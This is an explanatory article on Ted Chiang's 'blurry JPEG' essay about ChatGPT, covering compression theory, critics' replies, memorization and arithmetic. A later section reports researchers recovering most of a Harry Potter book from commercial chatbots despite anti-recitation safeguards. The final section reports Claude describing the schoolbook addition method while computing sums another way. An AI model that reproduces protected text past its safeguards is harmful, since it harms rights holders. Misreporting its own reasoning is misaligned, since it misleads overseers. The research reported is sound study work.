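# Ted Chiang's essay "ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web"

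## What the essay says and how it spread

*ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web* is an essay by the American science-fiction writer Ted Chiang, which The New Yorker published on 9 February 2023. ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, had been open to the public for about ten weeks. It runs on a large language model, which is a neural network that engineers train to predict the next piece of text and then, usually, train further to answer requests. A neural network is a program that learns from examples by adjusting a very large set of internal numbers. Chiang compares a large language model to a photograph saved in a file too small to keep the fine detail. He thinks the comparison explains why ChatGPT is fluent, why it invents facts, and why people credit it with understanding.

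Chiang was born in Port Jefferson, New York, in 1967, according to SF Encyclopedia's *Chiang, Ted*. He had published little more than two collections of stories in 34 years, many of which had won science fiction's main prizes, according to Michigan Public's *Writer Ted Chiang on AI and grappling with big ideas* (2024). One of the stories, "Story of Your Life", became the film *Arrival*. His essay on ChatGPT, written for general readers, argues by analogy and begins with a photocopier.

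### The photocopier

In 2013 workers at a German construction company copied the floor plan of a house on a Xerox photocopier. The original gave the areas of the three rooms as 14.13, 21.11 and 17.42 square metres, but the copy gave all three as 14.13. The company consulted David Kriesel, a computer scientist, because a modern photocopier is largely a computer. It scans the page, saves the scan as an image file, compressed to save space, and prints the file.

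Compression has two steps. Encoding makes a file smaller, and decoding restores it. If the restored file is identical to the original, the compression is lossless. Zip archives work this way, and people rely on lossless methods for text and computer programs, where one wrong character can do real damage. If decoding yields only an approximation, the compression is lossy, because the encoder discarded information that no decoder can recover. Photographs, music and video usually tolerate some loss, and JPEG, the common format for photographs, is lossy. Heavy lossy compression discards enough information to cause noticeable flaws, called compression artifacts, such as fuzziness in a small JPEG or a tinny sound in a low-bitrate MP3.

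The Xerox machine saved its scans in JBIG2, a format for black-and-white images. Its software grouped similar-looking patches of the page, stored one patch from each group, and printed it in place of all the others. The three area labels were small and similar, so the machine stored only "14.13" and printed it three times.

If the labels had come out as grey smudges, anyone reading the plan would have gone back to the original. With a crisp "14.13", readers had no such reason to check, and this is the point Chiang takes from the story. Kriesel reports in *Xerox scanners/photocopiers randomly alter numbers in scanned documents* that the staff caught the mistake only because a room visibly larger than its neighbour had the smaller number. In a table of costs, a 65 had turned into an 85, which someone noticed because the figures in such tables normally run in ascending order. Both times, someone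 happened to know enough about houses or price lists to be suspicious. By then the fault had gone unreported for eight years in a family of machines with hundreds of thousands of units in use.

Kriesel's account also differs from the essay in two places. Chiang dates Xerox's repair to 2014, but the first software patches came out on 22 August 2013. More importantly for the analogy, Kriesel does not blame the JBIG2 format, which also has a lossless mode. In that mode the software still groups similar pieces of the image, but it also stores the difference between each piece and its stand-in, so that the decoder can restore the right digits. Xerox's software seems to have skipped this correction, and Kriesel calls the result a bug. So Chiang uses a fault that Xerox could fix to illustrate a kind of program that, in his view, depends on losing information to work.

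### One per cent of the space

Chiang connects photocopiers to chatbots by asking the reader to imagine losing access to the internet forever. You can first save a copy of all the text on the web, but your private server has only one per cent of the space needed. Lossless compression cannot shrink the text that much, so you write a lossy algorithm that uses practically unlimited computing power to find and store very subtle statistical regularities in the text. The server no longer holds the exact words, so you cannot search it for a quotation. Instead, you add an interface that takes questions and returns the gist of what the server holds.

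Chiang writes that this setup sounds a lot like ChatGPT, which he calls "a blurry jpeg of all the text on the Web". The blur is hard to see because the answers are grammatical sentences, equally clear whether they are right or wrong, like the labels on the floor plan. The one per cent figure is hypothetical, not a measurement of any actual model, though Chiang goes on to reason from it.

Chiang argues that a user who wants an exact sequence of words from ChatGPT will only ever get an approximation. He describes hallucinations, the plausible but false statements that language models produce, as compression artifacts, and says we should expect a good deal of fabrication when ninety-nine per cent of the original has been lost. He also says that when somebody asks ChatGPT to describe losing a sock in the dryer in the style of the Declaration of Independence, it interpolates between two known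 points, much as an image program fills in a missing pixel by averaging its neighbours.

Chiang then considers the idea that the best way to compress a text is to understand it. He answers that GPT-3, the model from which OpenAI built ChatGPT, got most five-digit sums wrong, so what it did only superficially resembled arithmetic. He suggests that ChatGPT seems to understand because it paraphrases, as a good student would; if it answered in verbatim quotations, we would see it as a slightly better search engine. He doubts that anyone can get rid of the fabrication while keeping the harmless rewording, though he doesn't rule it out. He also predicts that OpenAI will try to keep the output of language models out of the training text for its next model, GPT-4, because training on that output would be like saving a JPEG over and over, which makes the image worse. He says he would give up the analogy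 once models produce text as good as the text they were trained on.

### Writing, and the use of a copy

Toward the end of the essay, Chiang asks whether a language model can help people write something original. He accepts that some artists could exploit ChatGPT's quirks, as others have done with photocopiers. But he adds that most artists don't use photocopiers in their work, and nobody thinks this puts them at a disadvantage. He mainly objects to the more common proposal that the model should produce the boilerplate, or a first draft, so that the writer can focus on the creative parts.

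Chiang objects to starting from generated text because of its effect on the writer. He argues that people must write a lot of unoriginal work before they can write anything original, because hours of choosing words and rearranging sentences teach them how prose conveys meaning. In his view, students who skip this practice will not acquire the skill to write something original, and experienced writers still need to draft because some ideas come only through drafting. He thinks a model's output resembles a human first draft only superficially. A first draft, he writes, is "an original idea expressed poorly", and its author's dissatisfaction with the gap between what they wrote and what they meant guides the rewriting. Someone who starts from generated text has clear sentences but lacks that dissatisfaction.

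Chiang's argument about writing hardly depends on compression. It would apply equally to a ghostwriter who hands over a competent, conventional draft. A reader can therefore accept either the JPEG comparison or the advice about writing and reject the other. The argument rests on Chiang's experience of the craft, and he concedes that no one can speak for all writers. It is most persuasive about students. It applies less to someone who writes the draft alone and later uses a model as a critic or copy-editor, a use Chiang does not discuss.

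*Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) cites a finding that readers judge individual stories written with a model's help to be more creative, but that these stories are more similar to one another. It also describes a study of more than four million artworks in which, among artists using AI, those who actively explored ideas and were selective about the output got the best ratings from their peers. Both findings fit a milder version of Chiang's view, in which the harm comes from accepting the model's first output. Neither tests his main claim that people who skip the drudgery never develop the skill.

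Chiang took the point further in *Why A.I. Isn't Going to Make Art*, published in The New Yorker in August 2024. He argued that art results from a great many choices, perhaps ten thousand in a ten-thousand-word story. Someone who types a hundred-word prompt makes about a hundred choices and leaves the program to fill in the rest from other people's. He compared students who have ChatGPT do their assignments to people bringing a forklift into the weight room.

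The 2023 essay ends by questioning how useful language models are in general. Chiang says that if we were losing the internet, a model that did not fabricate might be a good thing to have on a server. But we are not losing it, and he asks how much use a blurry copy is to people who still have the original.

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, replied in June 2023 in *Metaphors for AI, and why I don’t like them*, on the blog Windows on Theory. He grants that the comparison is true in a sense, since a model with 175 billion weights (the internal numbers that hold what it has learned) is far smaller than the internet. But he objects that Chiang treats this as the essential fact about ChatGPT, as though it were a degraded version of Google. In response to Chiang's closing question, he points out that ChatGPT already had 100 million users when the essay appeared, so many people had found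 it useful.

This works as a reply to the rhetorical question, because Chiang expects the answer "not much" and a hundred million people had at least thought ChatGPT worth trying. But the number is little evidence of what they got out of it. Many probably tried it out of curiosity, and a user who came away with a convincing falsehood counts the same as one who came away with the truth. The faulty Xerox machines also had many satisfied users. Popularity doesn't count against the comparison itself either, because lossy copies, such as photographs on a phone, are often very useful.

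Barak's post contains a stronger answer, in a passage where he argues against a different metaphor. People use ChatGPT as a tutor, research aid, writing assistant and coding assistant, and much of that work has no original to consult. For example, no web page explains the mistake in a program somebody wrote this morning. Chiang's question assumes the user wants something already published and must choose between a good copy and a bad one.

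Clinical trials have since come closer to testing the question as he put it, because they compare a model with the reference sources people would otherwise use. In a 2024 randomized trial that Lin describes, GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than doctors with conventional resources. Doctors who had access to GPT-4 scored only 2 points higher than those without it, a difference that chance could explain. In a follow-up trial using the same cases, the doctor and the model assessed each case separately, and the model then wrote a synthesis of the two assessments. Doctors' accuracy rose to between 82 and 85 per cent, compared with 75 per cent with conventional resources. The model was therefore useful even when doctors had the original sources, but the benefit depended heavily on how they worked with it.

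The choice between copy and original is also less sharp than it was in early 2023. Lin reports that PaperQA2, a system in which a language model finds and reads full scientific papers before answering, reached 85.2 per cent precision on a test of questions about the scientific literature. Human experts with doctoral-level training, full internet access and up to a week for each set of questions reached 73.8 per cent. The model in PaperQA2 reads the originals, which Chiang's server could not do because it was cut off from the internet.

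### How the phrase travelled

The programmer Simon Willison, whose weblog many software developers follow, recommended the essay on the day it appeared, calling its comparison "a brilliant analogy" in his post *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web* (2023). The newsletter NextDraft, in *Blurred Speech*, introduced it as the article "all my nerd friends are raving about today". The blogger Ann Althouse praised only the title, which she judged the most effective headline she had read in a long time, in a post also headed *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web* (2023). The weblog kottke.org recommended the essay as "a fantastic piece". Three days later Punya Mishra, a professor of education, praised it as "one of the best descriptions of the technology" in *ChatGPT as a blurry jpeg of the web* (2023). In early March Chiang and Willison discussed ChatGPT together on *Forum*, a call-in programme on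 the Californian radio station KQED.

These early admirers were mostly writers, programmers and teachers. Machine-learning researchers were more critical and disputed the technical side of the comparison within days.

In May 2023, Chiang proposed another metaphor in The New Yorker, likening AI to a management-consulting firm such as McKinsey, which companies hire to cut costs. He had used the JPEG to explain how the model works, and now turned to why companies buy AI. That September, Time magazine published its first list of influential people in AI, as Jacobs (2023) explained in *How We Chose the TIME100 Most Influential People in AI*. In TIME's *The 100 Most Influential People in AI 2023*, Chiang comes first among the "Innovators", a group that also includes musicians, artists and company founders. The honour shows how prominent he had become as a commentator on AI that year, though the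 February essay can hardly be the only reason for it.

By 2024 researchers were studying the phrase itself. In April Brigitte Nerlich, who collects metaphors for AI, listed it among the "celebrity metaphors" in a post on a University of Nottingham blog (2024). Another was the "stochastic parrot", the linguist Emily Bender and her co-authors' name for a program that strings together likely sequences of words without reference to meaning. In November the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell published an essay in the journal Science, *The metaphors of artificial intelligence* (2024). In a passage that RightsTech (2024) reprinted, she takes the variety of the metaphors as evidence of how deeply people in the field disagree about what language models are. She discussed seven of the most widely used metaphors, including the blurry JPEG, on the podcast Many Minds (2026).

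Chiang's analogy has considerable competition from other accounts of language models. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025), by Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik and colleagues, groups the models with markets and bureaucracies as ways in which a society organizes and passes on information. Like Chiang's essay, the paper rejects treating a model as a mind, but it focuses on institutions rather than on the model itself.

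Teachers have also used the essay. A University of Pittsburgh website hosts a copy, and three years after his first post Mishra returned to the phrase in *The Mirror and the Black Box* (Mishra and Henriksen, 2026). Mishra and Henriksen sort metaphors for AI into seven levels, from the mechanical to the mythical. They put the blurry JPEG at the bottom, among the "pure tool" metaphors, with the Swiss Army knife and "spicy autocomplete". They think these metaphors highlight the mechanical process and the compression of data, but hide the models' emergent abilities, sensitivity to context and capacity to surprise. They also note that everyday talk about AI drifts steadily toward the human end of the scale, a habit Chiang's analogy was partly meant to correct.

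In June 2026, Chiang published an essay in The Atlantic denying that AI is conscious. As Toohey (2026) recounts in *Ted Chiang argues an LLM chatbot is as conscious as Microsoft Word*, he compares the chatbot to a fictional character. A model can write a conversation between Julius Caesar and Genghis Khan, and no one thinks this brings either man to life. The chatbot is just as fictional when the model writes a conversation between a helpful chatbot and a user, even if a real person types the user's lines.

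Meanwhile, other people had begun using the older phrase in their own ways. Lin, writing in the journal PNAS Nexus in July 2026, describes it as a compression analogy of limited scope that becomes a "folk theory", an informal explanation that guides how people act, when they apply it to everything a language model does. Lin also describes a model's weights as a lossy compression of its training data, but objects to the word "just", which turns "this is a compressed copy" into "this is only a compressed copy". Later users of the phrase are not solely responsible for that step, since Chiang's essay itself moves from how a model stores text to whether it understands, whether anyone should search with it and what it is good for.

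## In what sense a language model is a compressed copy of text

Information theorists have long known that predicting text and compressing it are the same task. Claude Shannon proved the central theorem in 1948. It applies directly to language models, but it describes lossless compression rather than the lossy kind Chiang has in mind.

### Prediction as compression

A language model handles text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. Given the tokens so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A sender and a receiver who both have the model can use these probabilities to shorten a message, by giving short codes to likely tokens and long codes to unlikely ones. In the best possible code, a token with probability p takes −log₂ p bits. A token with a probability of one half takes one bit, a token with a probability of one quarter takes two, and a token that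 is certain to come next takes none.

Suppose the model gives the four tokens of a short message probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.9. Encoding them takes 1, 2, 0.32 and 0.15 bits, or about 3.5 bits in all. A model with no information about language would give all 50,000 tokens in its vocabulary the same probability. Each token would then take 15.6 bits and the message about 62, and the whole difference is due to the first model's better predictions.

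An encoder can't send 0.15 of a bit, so it uses arithmetic coding, which turns the entire message into a single number between 0 and 1. It divides that interval into segments, one for each possible token, each as wide as the token's probability. It keeps the segment of the token that occurs, divides that segment in the same way for the next token, and so on. After the four tokens above, the remaining segment is 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.09 wide, and five bits are enough to identify it. Rounding adds at most two bits, however long the message is. The receiver runs the same model, makes the same divisions, and recovers each token exactly by checking which segment contains the number.

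Engineers train a language model by adjusting its weights to reduce the average of −log₂ p over the tokens of real text, where p is the probability the model assigns to each token. That average is also the length of the compressed text in bits per token, so training a language model also trains a compressor, even if no one uses it as one.

Chiang's essay leaves out the code, the string of bits that, combined with the model, restores a text perfectly. The code serves the same purpose as the differences stored in the lossless mode of Xerox's image format. When ChatGPT answers a question, it has no code to follow, so the software picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities. This is equivalent to running the decoder on random bits. The output is text to which the model assigns a high probability, but nothing makes it match a particular original.

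Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, tried the lossless method with real models. Using Llama 2 7B, a Meta model with seven billion weights, they compressed the first billion bytes of a 2006 copy of English Wikipedia to 8.9 per cent of the original size. The widely used program gzip reached 32.3 per cent, or 48.1 per cent when it compressed the text in separate pieces of 2,048 bytes, as the model did. But the receiver also needs the model, which takes up 14 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. If the model counts as part of the compressed file, the total is 1,409 per cent of the original size.

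A tiny model with 3.2 million weights, trained on the first tenth of the same file, did far better on that stricter count. It compressed the file to 17.7 per cent of its original size with its weights included, while the best conventional compressor managed 23.0. A large model saves more space than its weights take up only when it compresses terabytes of text, which is roughly the amount it is trained on.

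The 8.9 per cent measures how well Llama 2 predicts Wikipedia, not how much of Wikipedia its weights contain. Delétang and colleagues also found that Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model that had learned mainly from text, compressed photographs better than PNG and recorded speech better than FLAC, formats designed for those jobs. Chinchilla had almost certainly never seen the pictures. It picked up the regularities of each piece from the part it had already processed.

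### The dispute of February 2023

The researchers who debated Chiang's essay mostly focused on the other sense, in which the weights alone are a lossy copy of the training text. Kevin Murphy, who wrote a standard machine learning textbook, tweeted that "MLE training is exactly lossy compression". MLE, or maximum likelihood estimation, means choosing the weights that make the training text as probable as possible. Delip Rao, another researcher, said he did not accept the analogy, particularly with JPEG.

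The most careful defence came from Kyunghyun Cho, in *Are JPEG and LM similar to each other?*, which he wrote after an exchange with Rao. Cho asks what compression does to a distribution, meaning the range of possible images or texts and how probable each one is. JPEG discards fine detail, so many different originals end up as the same compressed image. This leaves fewer probable images, which take fewer bits to describe. Training a language model likewise replaces the distribution of human writing with a simpler one that approximates it.

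The approximation can go wrong in two ways. The model may miss some probable texts, or it may give a high probability to texts that were not in the original distribution. The second error is a defect in image compression, because a JPEG should not show something that was never in the photograph. But Cho argues that it makes a language model useful, since a model that gave no probability to unseen sentences could only repeat sentences it had seen. Researchers call this ability to handle new cases generalization, and Cho thinks the interesting question is why the errors in language models so often turned out to be desirable.

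Cho therefore accepts Chiang's premise but rejects the pessimistic conclusion. If Cho is right, the difference between the model and the original text produces both the fabrications and the sensible new sentences, so there is no point in criticizing the difference itself.

In Computational Complexity's *Blurry JPEG or Frozen Concentrate* (2023), the theoretical computer scientist Lance Fortnow compares a language model to frozen orange juice concentrate instead of a blurry JPEG. He suggests treating everything people have written as a random sample of what they might have written. A Wikipedia article, for example, is only one of many good articles that could have been written on its topic. In his account, training removes the randomness, as a factory removes water to make concentrate. Generation adds fresh randomness, which produces another article on the topic that need not resemble the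 original.

Fortnow states this in terms of Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given text. One can split such a program into two parts. The first describes a set of m similar texts, and the second uses log₂ m bits to identify the given text within that set. Their combined length roughly equals the complexity of the text. Arithmetic coding has a similar division between model and code. ChatGPT keeps the first part and replaces the second with a random choice.

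A reader objected under the post that Chiang never meant a byte-for-byte original, and that the "picture" is the knowledge and grammar in the training text, which the model is meant to reproduce. The objection has some merit, because Fortnow's account works well for wording, where one choice is often as good as another, but less well for facts. A town has only one population, so choosing the number at random produces an error. Fortnow also expects mistakes, because no algorithm can find the ideal program.

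In Better Programming's *ChatGPT is not just lossy compression*, Yann Le Du doubts that the comparison is very informative. He concedes Murphy's point about the mathematics, but argues that if fitting any law to data counts as lossy compression, then physics is a lossy compression of the world, and one might as well tweet that "maths is exactly lossy compression". He also lists practical differences. A damaged fragment of an image file is useless, whereas a language model can continue almost any fragment of text, including one that nobody has written before.

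Le Du also points out that a compressed file always decodes to the same result, while ChatGPT's answers vary, but this difference is weaker. Lemley and Cooper (2026) explain in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* that the variation comes from the software that picks the tokens. The weights stay fixed once training ends. If the software always picks the most probable token, the same prompt produces the same text, apart from small differences caused by the hardware.

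The software engineer Domenic Denicola considered Chiang's analogy a bad one and proposed replacing it with the simulator, an idea from an essay by a writer who uses the name Janus. In this analogy, the prompt sets up a situation, and the model works out, token by token, how the text would continue. ChatGPT is one character in such a simulation, a bland and helpful assistant. Denicola's best evidence is that the assistant could fail a simple word problem and then solve it when the user asked it to simulate a college algebra teacher. Chiang's analogy would not lead readers to expect this improvement, since a blurry picture stays blurry. The weights were the same both times, so the wrong answer did not mean that training had discarded the information.

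Still, both descriptions can be true, because the simulator account describes how a model responds to a prompt and the compression account describes how training produced the weights. Denicola warns that the purpose of training is a poor summary of the resulting system. This counts against Chiang's habit of inferring what a model is from what it was trained to do, but it does not affect the mathematics of compression.

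### Between two points

These replies also bear on Chiang's claim that ChatGPT interpolates between the lost sock and the Declaration of Independence, two points in "lexical space". An image program can fill in a missing pixel by averaging its neighbours, so if they have brightness 100 and 140, it fills in 120. Words have no such average, since no token lies halfway between "sock" and "liberty".

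Averaging the probabilities from laundry advice and eighteenth-century state papers would produce a jumble of the two vocabularies. Every sentence of a successful parody has to fit the Declaration's order of argument while replacing the colonies with a sock. Willison, in recommending the essay, called the process "grammatically correct interpolation", and grammatical correctness already requires more than averaging.

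Fortnow's account fits the example better. The model draws from the small set of texts someone might have written that are about lost socks and also sound like the Declaration. On Cho's account, the model gives such texts a reasonable probability even if the training text contained none. Both accounts are compatible with interpolation in a looser sense, in which a model combines features of the texts it has learned from and rarely goes far beyond them. But this looser claim would also describe most people who write parodies, and it is hard to test.

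### Measuring what training discards

Le Du's complaint would be much weaker if a measure of compression revealed something new about a model. *Learning Is Forgetting* (Conklin, Hosking and colleagues, 2026) looked for such a measure in models' representations, the lists of numbers that a model computes for each token it processes. The paper estimated how much information these carry about the text the model has processed so far, and how much about the text that follows. An ideal lossy compressor keeps only the information about its input that helps with prediction, so the ratio of information about the following text to information about the earlier text approaches one.

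They followed the models with 1, 7 and 32 billion weights in OLMo2, a family whose developers publish snapshots from training. In the two larger models, the representations first gained information about the coming text. Then, for most of the training, they lost information about the input and moved towards the ideal. The smallest model completed only the first phase.

The team then tested 47 open-weight models, which anyone can download, and found that those closer to the ideal ratio tended to have higher average scores on six benchmarks. The correlation was 0.52, where 1 is a perfect match. The amount of information about the following text did not predict the scores by itself. The scores correlated more strongly, at 0.76, with how much the representations distinguished answers that people preferred from answers they rejected.

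The comparison can be tested, and the results favour Cho's version of it, since the models that discarded more of what they did not need tended to perform better. The evidence is correlational, and the ratio did not predict how well models follow instructions. The estimates also cover only runs of up to four tokens, because longer ones recur too rarely to measure. Most importantly, Conklin and colleagues measured what a model discards from the text it is processing, which leaves open how much of its training text the weights retain.

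### Where the picture is sharp

Chiang's claim that ChatGPT will only ever approximate a quotation must be right for most of the web, because the weights have too little room to store the exact text. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small models on random strings, which contain no patterns, so a model can predict them only by storing them. The models stored at most about 3.6 bits per weight, however much data they received.

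At that rate, a model with 8 billion weights could store about 29 billion bits. Meta trained a model of this size on 15 trillion tokens, which leaves about one five-hundredth of a bit for each token. Even at the compression rate Llama 2 achieved on Wikipedia, a four-character token takes up nearly three bits. The model therefore has room for less than a thousandth of its training text, far below the one per cent in Chiang's example of the imaginary server.

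The figure of 3.6 bits per weight is disputed. Earlier work found about 2. In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) attribute the finding that storage grows only in proportion to the number of weights to limited training and tuning. In their tests, with up to 49,920 random facts, the size of a model's internal vectors had to grow only with the logarithm of the number of facts. However, they counted the table that holds a vector for each name separately, and that table grew with the number of facts. In any case, a 16-bit weight cannot hold more than 16 bits, and even at that limit the 8-billion-weight model could store less than one per cent of its training text.

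A model stores some texts much more exactly than others. In *The Files Are in the Computer*, Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024) correct Chiang's image by pointing out that "not all parts of the JPEG are equally or completely blurry". They say that a model has memorized a text if a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of the text can be reconstructed from the model. In one of their examples, GPT-4 reproduced, with only scattered changes, several paragraphs of a New York Times investigation of the taxi trade.

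Companies often reply that their models learn patterns and do not store texts. Cooper and Grimmelmann answer that a pattern can be arbitrarily specific. For example, "widely" comes before "regarded" in the first sentence of *The Restaurant at the End of the Universe*, and a model that learns enough patterns of this sort has learned the book. Counting bits leads to the same conclusion. If the model gives each successive token of a passage a probability close to 1, the passage takes very few bits to encode, and the model can restore the text without the code.

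In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 language models for memorized passages from 200 books. They counted 50 tokens as memorized if the model, given the 50 tokens before them, had at least a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing them exactly. Using the model's predictions, those 50 tokens can be encoded in at most about ten bits, compared with about 780 bits if every token in a 50,000-token vocabulary were treated as equally likely.

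Most of the models had memorized little or nothing of most of the books. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorized about 0.6 per cent of the passages in a random sample from the collection that supplied the books. But it had memorized almost all of *1984* and of the first Harry Potter book, of which the team generated a nearly perfect copy. It had memorized less than 0.4 per cent of *Sandman Slim*, a novel by one of the writers then suing Meta.

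Repetition probably explains much of the difference. As a check, the team tested one of the books on Phi 4, a model whose training text did not include whole copyrighted books. It could reproduce only a few widely quoted passages, including verses from the King James Bible and a line from a Barack Obama speech. Morris and colleagues instead removed duplicates from the training text. With enough text, their models were hardly more likely to reproduce passages from it than passages from outside it.

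Commercial chatbots have safeguards against reciting copyrighted text, but their weights can still contain it. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. They recovered 95.8 per cent of the first Harry Potter book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8 per cent from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3 per cent from Grok 3 and 4.0 per cent from GPT-4.1. They do not treat these figures as a ranking, because the settings differed between models. They tried eleven books still in copyright, and most attempts yielded a tenth of the text or less.

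Chiang's "only ever" is therefore false, but his advice to anyone looking for a quotation still holds. A model may well reproduce the opening of a famous novel word for word but invent a paragraph of an obscure one, so the reader still has to check the original.

Courts disagree on whether a model's weights contain copies in the legal sense. Lemley and Cooper report that a Munich court found copies of song lyrics in ChatGPT in 2025, that an English court reached the opposite conclusion about the image generator Stable Diffusion, and that American courts have not yet faced the question. In 2026 the Munich court ruled against the music generator Suno and, according to The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026), compared what the model does to a JPEG or an MP3.

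## Whether compressing text well means understanding it

A model can store a novel word for word without understanding any of it. Chiang's essay considers the possibility that compressing text extremely well, unlike storing it, requires understanding it.

The idea comes from the AI researcher Marcus Hutter. Since 2006 he has offered a cash reward, the Hutter Prize, to anyone who can losslessly compress a one-gigabyte snapshot of Wikipedia further than the previous winner did. According to Chiang's essay, the zip format reduces the snapshot to about 300 megabytes, and the record in early 2023 was 115 megabytes. Hutter expects better compression to help researchers build human-level AI, partly because he thinks the greatest compression requires understanding the text. For example, a program that can apply the rule that force equals mass times acceleration can leave many words out of the physics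 pages and restore them later.

Chiang illustrates this with a file of a million worked sums. He says the best way to compress it would probably be to derive the principles of arithmetic and write a calculator program. A rough calculation supports him. If each line adds two random numbers below 100,000, recording those numbers takes about 33 bits. A compressor with no rule for addition must also record the answer, which takes about 17 more. A calculator program can compute the answer instead, which saves about two megabytes over the whole file, and the program is tiny by comparison.

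However, a compressor can save space even if it has learned the rule only imperfectly. A model that gave every correct answer a probability of only 0.1 would need 3.3 bits for each instead of 17, a saving about four fifths as large as the calculator's. Hutter's idea therefore applies to the best possible compressor, which must contain the rules, while a good one may have learned only part of them.

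Chiang uses arithmetic to argue that language models fall short of understanding. A program that had derived the principles of arithmetic would add long numbers as reliably as short ones, but GPT-3 got only about ten per cent of five-digit sums right. Most of the sums it got right are not on the web, so he accepts that it was not simply reciting them. He concludes that it had "a superficial approximation of the real thing, but no more than that". He reasons that if a model fails at a subject taught in elementary school, understanding probably does not explain its apparent grasp of economics.

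### GPT-3's sums

The scores come from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the OpenAI paper that introduced GPT-3. The paper tested the model on 2,000 random problems of each kind and counted only exact answers. The model did best when the prompt began with solved examples. The scores without examples come from *a survey on GPT-3* (2022).

For comparison, the last column of the table gives the score of an imaginary program that adds each column of digits perfectly but never carries a 1. There is a 55 per cent chance that two random digits add up to nine or less. The program gets a sum right only if this happens in every column except the leftmost, so its score for n-digit numbers is 0.55 to the power n − 1.

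| Digits in each number | Addition, with examples (%) | Subtraction, with examples (%) | Addition, no examples (%) | Addition without carrying, calculated (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 98.9 | 76.9 | 55 |
| 3 | 80.2 | 94.2 | 34.2 | 30 |
| 4 | 25.5 | 26.8 | 4.0 | 17 |
| 5 | 9.3 | 9.9 | 0.7 | 9 |

Chiang's figures are accurate, and they are GPT-3's best results. Without examples in the prompt, GPT-3 got less than 1% of five-digit additions right.

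Brown and colleagues noticed, as Chiang did, that GPT-3 often failed to carry the 1. Unlike him, they took the mistake as a sign that the model was attempting the calculation, since a memorized table would not produce it. They also searched the training text for their three-digit problems and found only 17 of the 2,000 additions and 2 of the 2,000 subtractions.

The comparison with the imaginary program suggests that both readings are partly right. To score 80 per cent on three-digit additions, GPT-3 must have solved at least seven in ten of those that required carrying. With five-digit numbers it did no better than a program that never carries, although the close match may be a coincidence, because GPT-3 made other mistakes too. It had apparently learned something that worked like carrying in short sums but failed in long ones. That is more than a superficial resemblance, but less than the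 principle of addition, which applies to numbers of any length.

### One model's failure

Chiang was writing in 2023 about a model from 2020, and even the paper that introduced it gave some reason to expect later models to do better. GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, solved nearly all the two-digit additions and subtractions it was given, while the next-largest model Brown and colleagues tested, with 13 billion, solved only about half.

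Part of the trouble was the way the software splits numbers into tokens. *Language Model Behavior* (2023), a survey of research, explains that a fixed vocabulary cuts large numbers in unpredictable places, which makes it harder for the model to line up the digits. *Evaluating Transformer Language Models on Arithmetic Operations Using Number Decomposition* (2023) describes training GPT-2, GPT-3's much smaller predecessor, on numbers broken into separate digits. GPT-2 then did very well on the four- and five-digit problems that had defeated GPT-3, but it did very poorly without the splitting. The survey also partly supports Chiang, however, because it reports that models do better on numbers that appear more often in text.

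A stricter test of whether a model has learned the principle is to give it longer numbers than it was trained on. *Limitations of Language Models in Arithmetic and Symbolic Induction* (2022) trained models on additions of one to five digits and tested them on up to thirty. One model, DeBERTa, was nearly perfect at the lengths it was trained on and got nothing right beyond them. Models that learned from a step-by-step demonstration of the procedure scored 100 per cent at every length. So a language model can apply the general rule, but in this experiment it needed more help than a set of sums with their answers.

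Later models do better even without training aimed at arithmetic. In *Modular Arithmetic* (2025), Llama 3 8B, which has less than a twentieth as many weights as GPT-3, answered every simple addition and subtraction problem correctly before any such training. It also handled the digits in each position separately, even though a single token could contain several digits. *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models* (2024) is closer to Chiang's view, reporting that Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, did not learn general rules for adding numbers of up to nine digits.

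How well the largest models do arithmetic depends heavily on whether they write out intermediate steps before answering, which developers call reasoning. GPT-3 had to answer straight away. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) reports that GPT-5 solved 98.4 per cent of additions and 97.8 per cent of multiplications with full reasoning, but only 76.6 per cent of additions and 14.2 per cent of multiplications with minimal reasoning. An answer had to have its first 15 significant digits right. Most people are likewise much better at multiplying long numbers with paper than without. Even with full reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved only 42.2 per cent of the multiplications.

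GPT-3's failure therefore did not show a limit of language models in general. But Chiang could fairly reply that compression alone does not explain other models' success, because developers also train models to reason after training them to predict text.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Test scores cannot show how a model reaches its answers. In March 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a study of this, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, on its research site, the Transformer Circuits Thread. The researchers identified features, which are patterns of activity that respond to particular kinds of input, inside Claude 3.5 Haiku and traced how they influenced one another and the answer.

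When Claude adds 36 and 59, it follows two paths at once. On one path, features for the approximate sizes of the two numbers lead to a feature for "the sum is near 92". On the other, a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 leads to a feature for "the sum ends in 5". The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. Claude doesn't need to carry the 1, because the first path gives the approximate total.

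When the researchers asked Claude how it got the answer, it described the schoolbook method: add the ones, carry the 1, add the tens. They conclude that it learned to explain sums by imitating the explanations in its training text, but learned to do them in a different way. This supports Chiang, who had complained that GPT-3 could not use the web's explanations of carrying. Claude was much better at arithmetic, but it too repeated the explanation without using the method it described.

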